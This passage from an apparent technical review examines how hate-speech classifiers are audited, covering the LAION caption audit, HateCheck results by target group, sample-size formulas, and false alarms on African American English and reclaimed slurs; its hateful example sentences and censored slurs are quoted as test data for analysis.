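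The authors know of no research on how pysentimiento's performance varies between kinds of English or between topics, and they ask others to repeat the audit with different detectors. They also warn against extrapolating from one crawl of the web to a bigger one. The smaller dataset's rate would have predicted at most 7.1 million flagged captions in the larger one, but their sample of the larger one implies about 8 million. They point out that the datasets also differed in how they were filtered. LAION kept only pairs whose image and text matched well according to CLIP, a model that compares the two, and it lowered the minimum match score from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. The looser filter may have let in worse captions, so the comparison can't show that size itself caused the increase.

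The paper also gives no false-positive rate for captions. The flagged share limits that rate to about 0.3%, which is very low, but a rate of 0.298% would produce the whole result for LAION-400M without a single hateful caption. That is not a realistic reading, since the paper reports captions about sexual violence against women, but the flagged share alone can't establish how many captions are hateful.

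An earlier version of the paper, *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (2023), lists five example captions with their scores. Each has at least one score above 0.5, so the combined rate would count all five. One is a political headline about spending on "illegal immigrants" and two are pornographic. The other two, a joke that a man should burn his trousers (0.517 for aggressive) and a description of a T-shirt with a rude slogan (0.559 for targeted), don't attack a protected group. "Hate content" is therefore too strong a name for everything the combined rate counts, though five examples are too few to estimate an error rate.

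### What the 2025 re-examination changed

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, ran the same hate model on the captions of the 376 million images in the smaller dataset that they could still download. They also used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender of the people in the images. All three scores exceeded the threshold more often for captions of images of women than for those of men. The researchers connect this with the model's focus on hate against women, and report that many of the high hatefulness scores were for sexual content.

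The gap between women and men could reflect real misogyny, unequal errors or both. HatEval's labels count attacks on women as hateful but not attacks on men, so a model trained on them is unlikely to flag attacks on men. Some of its training examples of misogyny are sexual insults, so it may also give high scores to captions that merely describe pornography. Some pornographic captions do degrade women, however, so a high score on sexual content isn't automatically a false positive, and only human labels could show which scores are correct.

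When Girrbach and colleagues rated the same captions with a tool that measures the emotional tone of words, however, 21% of the non-neutral captions for women were negative, compared with 33% for men. Both results can be true, since a small share of captions can be abusive or sexual even if the tone is generally pleasant. A reader who saw only the hate scores would get a very different impression of how the captions describe women.

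Birhane and colleagues' figures suggest that sexual content could greatly affect the comparison between datasets. In LAION-2B-en, 6.25% of captions scored above 0.5 for hatefulness when LAION's image filter had rated the picture as probably unsafe, which mostly means sexually explicit. For the other captions, the rate was 0.24%. The overall rate of 0.344% implies that images rated unsafe make up about 1.7% of the sample and that their captions account for roughly 30% of those flagged. If the smaller dataset had the same rates within each group but only about 1% unsafe images, the entire increase would come from the larger proportion of such images in LAION-2B-en. Whether this happened is unknown, because Birhane and colleagues didn't repeat the analysis on the smaller dataset, for which LAION provided three verbal safety categories instead of numerical scores.

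Girrbach and colleagues say that their results agree with the earlier audit, and on LAION-400M they do. But they used the same detector, so they would have repeated any systematic error, and they didn't score the larger dataset, LAION-2B-en. The audit still shows that LAION-2B-en has a higher share of captions that this detector scores highly than LAION-400M does. It doesn't show that hate itself increased by 12% without evidence that the detector's errors were the same in both datasets. It also doesn't establish 0.3% as the true share of hateful captions, which could be lower because of false positives or higher because of hate that a HatEval-trained model misses.

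LAION has since released a cleaned version of LAION-5B with about 5.5 billion pairs. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), the clean-up removed 2,236 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. It didn't target hateful captions, so most of those that Birhane and colleagues flagged are probably still in the data.

Labelling a modest number of flagged captions would show whether the share of captions that are both flagged and hateful really increased. If 60% of flagged captions were hateful in the smaller dataset and 52% in the larger, that share would be 0.179% in both. People could measure that difference in precision to within about four points by labelling 1,000 random flagged captions from each dataset. To find out how much hate the detector missed, they would also have to label unflagged captions, which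 would take far more work at such low rates.

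## Testing for missed hate against groups outside the training target

If a HatEval-trained model flags few texts about gay or disabled people, the collection may contain little hate against them, or the model may be missing it because HatEval labels hate against these groups as "not hate". A user can test for missed hate by giving the model hateful sentences about each group and counting how many it flags.

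### Sentences that differ only in the group named

The fairest comparison uses sentences that differ only in the group they name, such as "Refugees are vermin", "Gay men are vermin" and "Disabled people are vermin". Each sentence dehumanises a protected group, so a general hate detector should flag all three. Real tweets about these groups would make a poorer comparison because, as Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) point out in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, they also differ in topic, style and vocabulary, and any of these could cause a gap in the results.

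The test needs harmless sentences too, such as "I live with two refugees", because a model that flags every mention of a group will find all the hate against it. The user then calculates recall and the false-positive rate for each group. These are invented results for a model tested on 300 hateful and 300 harmless sentences per group, with 95% confidence intervals from the Wilson method:

| Group | Recall | False-positive rate |
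|---|---|---|
| Women | 82% (77% to 86%) | 20% (16% to 25%) |
| Muslims | 90% (86% to 93%) | 45% (39% to 51%) |
| Disabled people | 55% (49% to 61%) | 6% (4% to 9%) |

The model misses almost half of the hate against disabled people. It finds most of the hate against Muslims, but it also flags nearly half of the harmless sentences about them. Accuracy doesn't show this difference, since it is 72.5% for Muslims and 74.5% for disabled people. Lowering the threshold might be worth trying for texts about disabled people, but for texts about Muslims it would add to an already high number of false alarms.

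### HateCheck

The best-known test of this kind is HateCheck. Röttger and colleagues decided what it should cover by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. From this they listed 59 things a detector should be able to do. They kept 29 for which they could write short English texts with a clear label, and left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

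Eighteen of the 29 tests contain hateful texts, such as threats, slurs or insults with altered spelling. The other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants".

Röttger and colleagues built most cases from templates such as "[IDENTITY] are scum", which they filled in with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators checked each of the 3,901 cases. The researchers dropped 22 cases on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with every other case from the same templates. That left 3,728 cases, 2,563 hateful and 1,165 harmless.

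They then tested four systems. Two were BERT models that they had fine-tuned on tweets, one on 24,783 tweets labelled by Thomas Davidson's team and the other on 99,996 labelled by Antigoni Founta's team. The others were commercial: Google's Perspective, using its score for attacks on identity, and SiftNinja, from the company Two Hat. The tests took place around the end of 2020, so the results for the commercial systems are history. This was the accuracy of each system, in per cent:

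| | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| Harmless cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| All cases | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

A program that flagged every case would get 68.8% of them right, more than either BERT model did. Each model had reached a macro-F1 of about 0.70 on held-out tweets from its own dataset, but those scores did not predict how badly the models would do here.

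For the comparison between groups, Röttger and colleagues used only the cases that are identical apart from the group's name, 421 for each group:

| Accuracy, % | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Trans people | 69.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 26.4 |
| Gay people | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.8 | 25.9 |
| Black people | 69.8 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 26.6 |
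| Disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |
| Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 27.6 |
| Immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 25.9 |

The Davidson model did about half as well on women as on the other groups, and it found at most 47% of the hateful test cases about women. The published table doesn't separate hateful from harmless cases, so this upper limit is calculated from the sizes of the individual tests. At most 108 of the 421 cases for each group are harmless, which leaves at least 313 hateful ones, and the model got 147 of the cases about women right. By the same reasoning, the Founta model found at most half of the hateful cases about disabled people.

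The two models have the same architecture but fail on different groups, which suggests that the training tweets cause the difference. SiftNinja performs almost equally across the groups because it flags hardly anything about any of them.

### Reclaimed slurs, negation and counter speech

HateCheck's harmless cases caused the most trouble. The table gives the accuracy on some of the individual tests, again in per cent:

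| Test | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful use of slurs | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter speech that refers to hate | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Neutral statements that name a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
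| Positive statements that name a group | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |

Perspective found more hate than any other system, but it also flagged 96% of the sentences that negate hate. The Davidson model flagged about four in five neutral statements such as "We are a group of [IDENTITY]". SiftNinja correctly let through 96.2% of the negated sentences, but it also let through 91% of the hateful cases, so the first figure is not evidence that it can recognize negation.

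The average for reclaimed slurs hides large differences between words. The Davidson model correctly passed all 15 friendly uses of "b\*tch" and 17 of 19 uses of "n\*gga", but flagged all 47 uses of three slurs for gay people. The Founta model flagged every "n\*gga" and passed 11 of the 15 uses of "q\*eer". Both models seem to have learnt a usual label for each word and to apply it regardless of who is speaking.

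This may also explain the Davidson model's result for women. Its training data had a separate label for offensive tweets, and Röttger and colleagues merged those tweets with the harmless ones. If the annotators labelled most insults to women as offensive rather than hateful, the model would have learnt that such insults are not hate.

Passing HateCheck is weaker evidence than failing it. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only the absence of a particular weakness. The test cases average nine words, have no conversation around them and include little content specific to one group, such as misogynistic clichés.

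Perspective's accuracy on the matched cases was about 80% for every group. Jin and colleagues later tested the same identity-attack score on the more varied sentences of *GPT-HateCheck* (2024), which a language model wrote for the same seven groups and a second model checked. Recall was 95% or more for gay people, Black people and Muslims, but only 62% for women, 58% for immigrants and 55% for disabled people. Perspective may have changed between the two tests, but similar accuracy across groups on short templates doesn't guarantee similar recall on other text.

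### What related models suggest about the Cardiff model

The Cardiff hate model was not among the four systems, and no one seems to have published HateCheck results for it. The closest model with results is a RoBERTa-base model that Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned on nine of the 13 datasets used to train Cardiff NLP's newer model, including HatEval. It missed 44.2% of HateCheck's hateful cases and flagged 20.5% of the harmless ones. On HatEval's own test, the same model missed only 8.4% of the hate but flagged 77.6% of the harmless tweets.

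Bianchi and colleagues tested their models, trained on tweets about immigration, on HatEval and HateCheck. RoBERTa-base beat the Cardiff model on HatEval but got only 54% of HateCheck right. BERTweet did about as well as RoBERTa-base on HatEval but got only 47% of HateCheck right. Both did worse on HateCheck than flagging everything as hate, which gets 68.8% right, so a better HatEval score doesn't show that a model will recognise hate against other groups.

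There is also some evidence that training on HatEval favours its two target groups. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual HateCheck*, extended the test to ten more languages. They applied it to a multilingual model that Cardiff NLP had pretrained on tweets, after fine-tuning it on the Spanish half of HatEval and on Italian and Portuguese hate datasets. They report macro-F1 by group for three languages:

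| | French | Italian | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.709 | 0.701 | 0.745 |
| Immigrants | 0.668 | 0.724 | 0.740 |
| Muslims | 0.662 | 0.690 | 0.683 |
| Trans people | 0.654 | 0.676 | 0.710 |
| Black people | 0.615 | 0.677 | 0.667 |
| Disabled people | 0.612 | 0.644 | 0.726 |
| Gay people | 0.564 | 0.682 | 0.703 |

Women and immigrants are the top two groups in all three languages. This is suggestive at best, because the lead over the next group is only about one point in Italian and Mandarin, and two of the three training datasets were not HatEval. The 14.5-point gap between women and gay people in French is stronger evidence.

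Anyone can produce the missing HateCheck results for the original Cardiff model, because both the model and the test are free and scoring the 3,728 short texts takes minutes. These results would show how much recall differs between the model's two training targets and the other five groups.

### Why a model misses hate against a group

The most obvious reason a classifier misses hate against a group outside its training target is that its training data had no examples of it. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*. They trained a separate DistilBERT classifier on hate against each of ten groups and tested every classifier on every group. To limit other differences between the groups, they drew each group's hateful texts equally from the same four datasets and fixed the hateful share at 30%.

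A classifier's F1 for hate often fell from above 0.70 on the group it was trained on to below 0.40 on another group. Flagging every text in such a test gives an F1 of 0.46, so many of these classifiers scored lower on the new group than if they had flagged everything.

Classifiers transferred better between groups that people attack on similar grounds. Those trained on hate about race or religion did particularly badly on hate about gender and sexuality, but did better when tested on each other's category. Yoder and colleagues suggest that this is because hateful posts often blur race and religion, for instance by treating Muslims and Arabs as the same people. Whether a group was socially dominant or marginalised made less difference. The ten groups include neither immigrants nor disabled people, so readers can't use the study to predict which groups a HatEval-trained model will miss most.

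Much of the vocabulary of hate is also specific to the group targeted. Yoder and colleagues found that the words most typical of hate against each group included "oven" and "gas" for Jews, "bomb" and "terrorist" for Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" for LGBTQ+ people. None of these words is an insult by itself. A model fine-tuned on tweets about the border wall is unlikely to learn from them to associate "oven" with hate, though it may have picked up some of the history in pretraining.

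A classifier may miss hate because the group is unfamiliar or because the wording is. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a benchmark that tests these causes separately. Some of its posts put a group that is absent from the training data into familiar threats, insults and comparisons. Others aim new threats and insults at familiar groups, and a third set combines new groups with new wording. A model that fails only when the group is new probably needs more training examples that name the group. Adding group names to old sentences won't help much if the model fails when the insult is new.

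Implicit hate is even harder to detect, because a reader must supply what the text leaves out. In HateCheck, the Davidson model recognised 91% of explicit dehumanisation but only 71% of implicit derogation, such as "[IDENTITY] belong in a zoo". The Founta model recognised 81% and 61%. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) examined the hateful tweets that their detector confidently labelled harmless. Many depended on background knowledge. One, about the "alt-right" being proved right about nationalism, looks like ordinary political commentary to anyone who doesn't know what the alt-right is.

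Larger pretrained models seem to supply some of this knowledge. Cheremetiev and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the same tweets by American extremists and tested them on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about 13 minorities. A model with 560 million weights reached a macro-F1 of 0.71, and one with 7 billion reached 0.85. The models also differed in pretraining, so size may not explain the whole difference.

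If a classifier misses hate because its training data lacks examples, adding some should help. When Zheng and colleagues added half of their HateModerate examples to their RoBERTa model's training data, the share of hateful HateCheck cases it missed fell from 44.2% to 18.5%, while false alarms rose from 20.5% to 22.9%. However, HateModerate includes 457 examples taken from HateCheck, so the model may have trained on some of the test sentences.

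*PersonaHate* (2026) uses synthetic examples instead. Where a small language model was poor at detecting hate against a group, the paper compares training on about 2,000 examples about that group with training on about 67,000 examples spread over 34 groups. The larger set averages about 2,000 examples per group, so the comparison shows whether adding examples about other groups helps. *PersonaHate* reports that its synthetic data improved detection in most cases.

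New targets of hate can appear faster than anyone can label examples. Negretti and Raimundo (2024), in *Evaluating Hate Speech Detection to Unseen Target Groups*, collected about a million tweets on the war in Ukraine to study hate against Slavic people, a group they considered missing from existing datasets. In 20,000 of the tweets, they hid the grammatical subject of each sentence and checked whether a model trained on ToxiGen changed its label. The label changed for 7% of these tweets, compared with 33% of ToxiGen's sentences about Latino people and 35% of those about people with mental disorders.

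Negretti and Raimundo think the model's predictions changed so little because it hadn't learned the Slavic names. That is plausible, but nobody had labelled the tweets by hand, and many may not have been about a Slavic group. Hiding a word also produces odd text. In the ToxiGen groups, most changes were from "not hate" to "hate", which is hard to explain if the predictions depended mainly on the group's name. Replacing one name with another avoids producing odd text.

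### When the name of a group moves the score

A model can also react to a group's name too strongly. Cheremetiev and colleagues gave a detector built on the 7-billion-weight model several sentences that differ only in their subject:

| Sentence | Hate score |
|---|---|
| Jews are stupid | 0.69 |
| Muslims are stupid | 0.68 |
| Black people are stupid | 0.65 |
| Gay are stupid | 0.55 |
| White people are stupid | 0.53 |
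| They are stupid | 0.41 |

"They are stupid" should score lowest, because "they" could refer to a football team, but nothing similar justifies the differences between the named groups. At a threshold of 0.5 the detector flags all five, but at 0.6 it would miss the sentences about gay and white people. The pattern was similar for "The state should refuse entry to", which scored 0.70 when it ended in "Jews" and 0.61 when it ended in "white people".

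One sentence per group is only an illustration, since another adjective might change the order. Jin and colleagues compared groups using the 333 HateCheck templates that exist for all seven, leaving out those with slurs because slurs for different groups may not be equally hateful. For each template, they subtracted the median of the seven scores from each score, then averaged the differences by group. For the five groups named above, whose median score is 0.65, subtracting the median gives +0.04 for Jews and −0.12 for white people.

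All the models they tested gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people. The largest shift, about 34 points upwards for Black people, came from ToxDect-RoBERTa, a toxicity detector that its makers had trained specifically to reduce bias. The same groups tended to have low recall when Jin and colleagues moved on to *GPT-HateCheck*:

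| Recall, % | HateBERT | ToxDect-RoBERTa | Perspective | Llama Guard 3 (8 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 59 | 25 | 62 | 83 |
| Trans people | 78 | 35 | 85 | 95 |
| Gay people | 87 | 81 | 95 | 99 |
| Black people | 86 | 96 | 97 | 98 |
| Disabled people | 61 | 23 | 55 | 93 |
| Muslims | 85 | 97 | 95 | 99 |
| Immigrants | 76 | 36 | 58 | 79 |

Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety model, narrows the gaps but doesn't close them. It performs worst on hate against immigrants and women, the two groups HatEval covers, so anyone replacing a HatEval-trained model with a broader one should test the old target groups as well as the new ones.

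Jin and colleagues also tried a simple fix, subtracting each group's average shift from the score. For Perspective, this raised recall from 62% to 78% for women and from 55% to 75% for disabled people, while precision fell by only two or three points. Recall for Black people dropped from 97% to 84%. The fix did almost nothing for ToxDect-RoBERTa and Llama Guard, whose scores lie so close to 0 or 1 that a small shift rarely moves them across the threshold. It also requires knowing which group each text is about, which is easy with templates but not with real posts.

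### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose a user wants to know whether recall is 10 points lower for one group than for another. If the sentences for the two groups are unrelated, the number of hateful sentences needed per group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two recalls. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does.

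| Recall in the two groups | Hateful sentences per group |
|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | about 140 |
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| 80% and 70% | about 290 |
| 60% and 50% | about 385 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 |

The same formula gives the number of harmless sentences needed to compare false-positive rates. Telling 20% from 30% takes about 290 per group. HateCheck's matched cases include at least 313 hateful sentences per group, which is enough to detect a 10-point gap in recall. But they include at most 108 harmless sentences per group, which is enough to reliably detect only a much larger gap in false-positive rates, such as 20% against 37%.

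Matched sentences reduce the number of templates needed because only those that the model classifies differently for the two groups count towards the gap. Suppose it flags 15% of the templates for women but not for disabled people, and 5% for disabled people but not for women. Recall then differs by 10 points, and detecting this takes about 155 templates instead of 290. Most audits compare several groups, and six comparisons at the usual 5% significance level carry a risk of up to 26% that at least one will show a gap by chance. Dividing the 5% by six removes most of that risk but raises the requirement from 155 templates to about 240.

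A reasonable minimum test set has 250 hateful and 250 harmless templates, each filled in with women, immigrants and five other groups that matter for the project, for a total of 3,500 sentences. The test should use the same threshold and text cleaning as the real analysis, and compare each group with women, template by template. If 40 of the 250 hateful templates are flagged for women but not for disabled people, and 15 for disabled people but not for women, recall is 10 percentage points lower for disabled people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points.

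The templates need to vary. Twenty versions of "[IDENTITY] are scum" with different spelling mistakes will mostly get the same result, so testing all of them adds little to testing one. HateCheck's templates are a good start. The original Cardiff model was almost certainly not trained on them, because its weights date from November 2020, but newer models may have been. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's moderation model got only 1.1% of HateCheck wrong but 36.5% of the HateModerate test examples, so a near-perfect HateCheck score needs confirming on sentences that aren't public.

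Matched templates also leave out slurs, stereotypes and coded phrases used against only one group. To test these, the user needs real posts, perhaps 100 hateful ones per group. If the model flags 70 of the 100, recall is probably between 60% and 78%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious failure. These posts can't show why recall differs between groups, because they differ in more than the group they attack. The user also needs a separate test for errors that depend on who wrote a post, such as false alarms on African American English.

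People should label these posts, or at least check the labels. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, used GPT-5-mini to label machine-written texts about 34 groups and compared its labels with human ones on an earlier version of the benchmark. GPT-5-mini's F1 for hate was 0.865 overall, but 0.754 for texts about Asian people and 0.959 for texts about Christians. F1 stays the same when the two sets of labels swap roles, so a detector that agreed perfectly with the human labels would get those same scores if it were tested against GPT-5-mini's labels. The audit would show a 20-point gap between the two groups that came entirely from the labelling.

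## False alarms on dialect, reclaimed slurs and mentions of identity

A hate-speech classifier can flag posts by the people it is meant to protect, because some of them use words in friendly conversation that other people use as insults. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave the greeting "What's up, bro!" a toxicity score of 7% and "Wussup, n\*gga!" a score of 90%. The second greeting is harmless between speakers of African American English, a family of dialects that many Black Americans speak. Testing a classifier on sentences that differ only in the group they name can't reveal this kind of error, because the error depends on who is writing.

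### How harmless words become signs of hate

These false alarms often start with how researchers find tweets to label. Thomas Davidson's team built its 2017 dataset by searching Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hateful words and phrases. Some of these terms are common in African American English, so the dataset contains a disproportionate number of tweets in that dialect, many of them with a word from the list.

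Annotators then judge the tweets without knowing who wrote them. Someone unfamiliar with the dialect may mistake a greeting for abuse, and a majority vote doesn't help if most annotators make the same mistake. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, point out that 48% of the workers who labelled Antigoni Founta's dataset were in Venezuela, and that its makers hadn't considered whether these workers knew English well enough. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist.

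A model can learn to associate the name of a group with hate in the same way. If most of the training texts that mention gay people attack them, the model can reduce its training error by treating the word "gay" itself as evidence of hate.

### African American English in the 2019 studies

Both 2019 papers used a model by Su Lin Blodgett's team to tell which tweets were in African American English. The team had matched about 60 million tweets with US census data on the places they came from. From this data, the model learnt which words are typical of areas with many Black or many white residents, and it uses those words to estimate how likely a new tweet is to be in African American English or in "white-aligned" English.

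Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on Davidson's dataset and one on Founta's, then checked their errors on tweets held back from each dataset. The table shows how often the classifiers gave a label to tweets that the annotators had labelled as something else.

| Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (Davidson's data) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| "Hate speech" (Davidson's data) | 0.8% | 3.8% |
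| "Abusive" (Founta's data) | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| "Hateful" (Founta's data) | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The 46%, the best-known figure from this research, is the false-positive rate for the label "offensive" only. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) misquotes it as the rate for "hate speech/abusive language". The gap for the hate labels was much smaller, and in Davidson's data it was reversed. However, these rates were calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. If the annotators and the classifier both labeled a harmless tweet offensive, the classifier's result counted as correct, so the true rate of false alarms may be higher.

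Davidson and colleagues trained simple word-counting classifiers on five datasets and ran them on new tweets, sampled from 1.1 million by users who mostly wrote in African American English and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote in white-aligned English.

| Training data | Label | African American English | White-aligned English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
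| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The gap also appears in the hate labels here. Davidson and colleagues add that it would probably have been larger without a separate label for offensive language, because many of the "offensive" tweets would have been labeled hate instead. HatEval has no such label, so a model trained on it lacks this safeguard.

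### Is it the dialect or the swearing?

One objection is that the race of the people who wrote these tweets is unknown. Many Black Americans don't use the dialect online, and many people who use it aren't Black. Davidson and colleagues also concede a risk of circularity, because the words that identify the dialect may be the same words that trigger the hate classifiers. Sap and colleagues partly answered these objections by also running their classifiers on the tweets of 4,132 people who had reported their own race in a survey. The classifiers labeled Black users' tweets "offensive" 1.5 times as often as white users' tweets, compared with about twice as often when tweets were grouped by dialect. Black users don't write every tweet in the dialect, so the smaller ratio isn't a corrected version of the larger one, but it shows that the gap doesn't come only from the dialect model.

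A harder objection is that the tweets in African American English may really contain more profanity, in which case "offensive" could be the right label. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. Davidson and colleagues tested this by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. For tweets with "n\*gga", the gap in the hate labels closed or slightly reversed. The classifier trained on Founta's data labelled 91% of the tweets in African American English as hateful and 93% of the white-aligned ones. For tweets with "b\*tch", the same classifier labelled 7.4% of the tweets in African American English as hateful and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones, a wider gap than when tweets were not matched by word.

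A classifier can flag a word at the same rate in two groups' tweets and still be unfair, because one group may use the word far more often. "N\*gga" appeared in 2.25% of the tweets in African American English and in 0.15% of the others. A classifier that flags over 90% of the tweets containing the word in each group will flag about 20 in every 1,000 tweets in African American English for this word alone, compared with one or two in every 1,000 of the others. Most of the tweets in African American English that contain the word are probably harmless, since Davidson and colleagues note that African Americans typically use this spelling innocuously.

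In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effect of word choice from that of grammar. They fine-tuned BERT on the same two datasets and ran it on 50,000 tweets in African American English. They then replaced each swear word in about 6,000 tweets with a milder word of similar meaning and ran the models again.

| Tweets in African American English | "Offensive" (Davidson) | "Hate" (Davidson) | "Abusive" (Founta) | "Hate" (Founta) |
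|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28.5% | 0.9% | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| With swear words | 96.2% | 2.5% | 67.8% | 27.9% |
| The same tweets, swear words replaced | 64.1% | 1.9% | 51.0% | 5.5% |

With Founta's data, replacing the swear words removed four fifths of the hate labels. The effect on the "offensive" and "abusive" labels was smaller, perhaps because some swear words remained. In a check of 50 rewritten tweets, 11 either still contained a swear word or had changed in meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023) repeated the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* and confirmed the direction of the effect, but its size depended heavily on the list of replacement words.

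Among tweets in African American English, grammar seemed to matter little. Tweets with features such as "finna" (about to) or the habitual "be" in "he be working out" got the label "offensive" 25% to 29% of the time, about as often as the whole collection. Because the whole collection is in African American English, this comparison can't show whether a classifier penalises the dialect's grammar. A researcher would have to score the same sentence in both dialects to find out, which Harris and colleagues leave to future work.

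So the objection is right that swear words cause much of the gap, but that doesn't mean the flagged tweets are abusive. The model trained on Davidson's data labelled one tweet in the experiment, "Nah you my n\*gga bruh", as hate, although it is a declaration of friendship. When "man" replaced the slur, the model still labelled the tweet offensive.

Later studies found similar problems. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six scoring methods on tweets, YouTube data and two sets of spoken interviews. Most of the methods remained biased after controls for grammar, types of word and meaning. *Language, Identity, and Bias* (Dees, 2025) hand-labelled a set of tweets in African American English, which the 2019 studies had not done for their new tweets. Several detectors, including a fine-tuned DistilBERT, still did poorly on this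 set.

### Reclaimed slurs in posts by LGBTQ people

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the insulted group use without hostility, often as a label for themselves. The four detectors tested with HateCheck flagged most such uses as hate. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2021 study of well-known American drag queens, in which a toxicity scorer rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. This was partly because the performers use mock rudeness among themselves to practise coping with real hostility.

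In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) measured how much judgments of harm depend on the author's identity. They collected tweets with apparently harmless uses of slurs from people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They turned these tweets into 109 templates and filled them with eight different slurs. Each text went to two of six transgender or non-binary annotators, who judged it first as if the author belonged to the group that the slur refers to, then as if the author did not. The annotators considered 15.5% of the texts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second.

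A classifier that sees only the text has to give a post the same answer whether or not its author belongs to the group, so it can't do well in both cases. The models Dorn and colleagues tested did badly on posts by group members. GPT-3.5 found 97% of the harmful ones, but its precision was only 0.18, compared with about 0.16 for flagging every post.

Some texts show that their author belongs to the group, for instance with a phrase such as "some of us". Dorn and colleagues report results for 464 such texts, and the published recalls are consistent with only 15 of them being harmful. If that count is right, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged somewhat over half of the harmless texts, Detoxify (a free toxicity classifier) a little under half, and Perspective just under a fifth. Which slur a template contained also explained at least 19% of the variation in the three large language models' scores, but at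 most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements.

These rates are closer to a worst case than to an average. Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic, so the collection leaves out the reclaimed slurs that Detoxify scored correctly. The language models they tested are also old now.

The most recent large test is MultiPRIDE, a 2026 shared task in which nineteen teams tried to distinguish reclaimed uses of LGBTQ-related terms from all other uses. Five native speakers, from a pool of 165, labelled each of the 4,983 social media posts (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026, *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*). The organisers tried to balance the annotators by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ+.

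| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Reclaimed | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Agreement between annotators (0 is chance) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best macro-F1 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Organisers' fine-tuned baseline | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The English result is poor. A program that never labeled anything as reclaimed would reach a macro-F1 of 0.48. But the annotators hardly agreed with each other, so the labels limit how well any system could do.

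The Italian result overstates how well the systems recognise reclaimed slurs. Some respelled forms of an Italian slur for gay men appeared in the test set only in reclaimed posts, while 451 of 456 uses of "trans" were not reclaimed. A system could therefore get many posts right by memorising words. The organisers had also searched for words such as "pride" and "rainbow" to find more reclaimed uses, and they warn that systems may rely on these cues. A classifier has far fewer cues when someone uses a slur affectionately in a message about dinner.

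### Neutral mentions of a group

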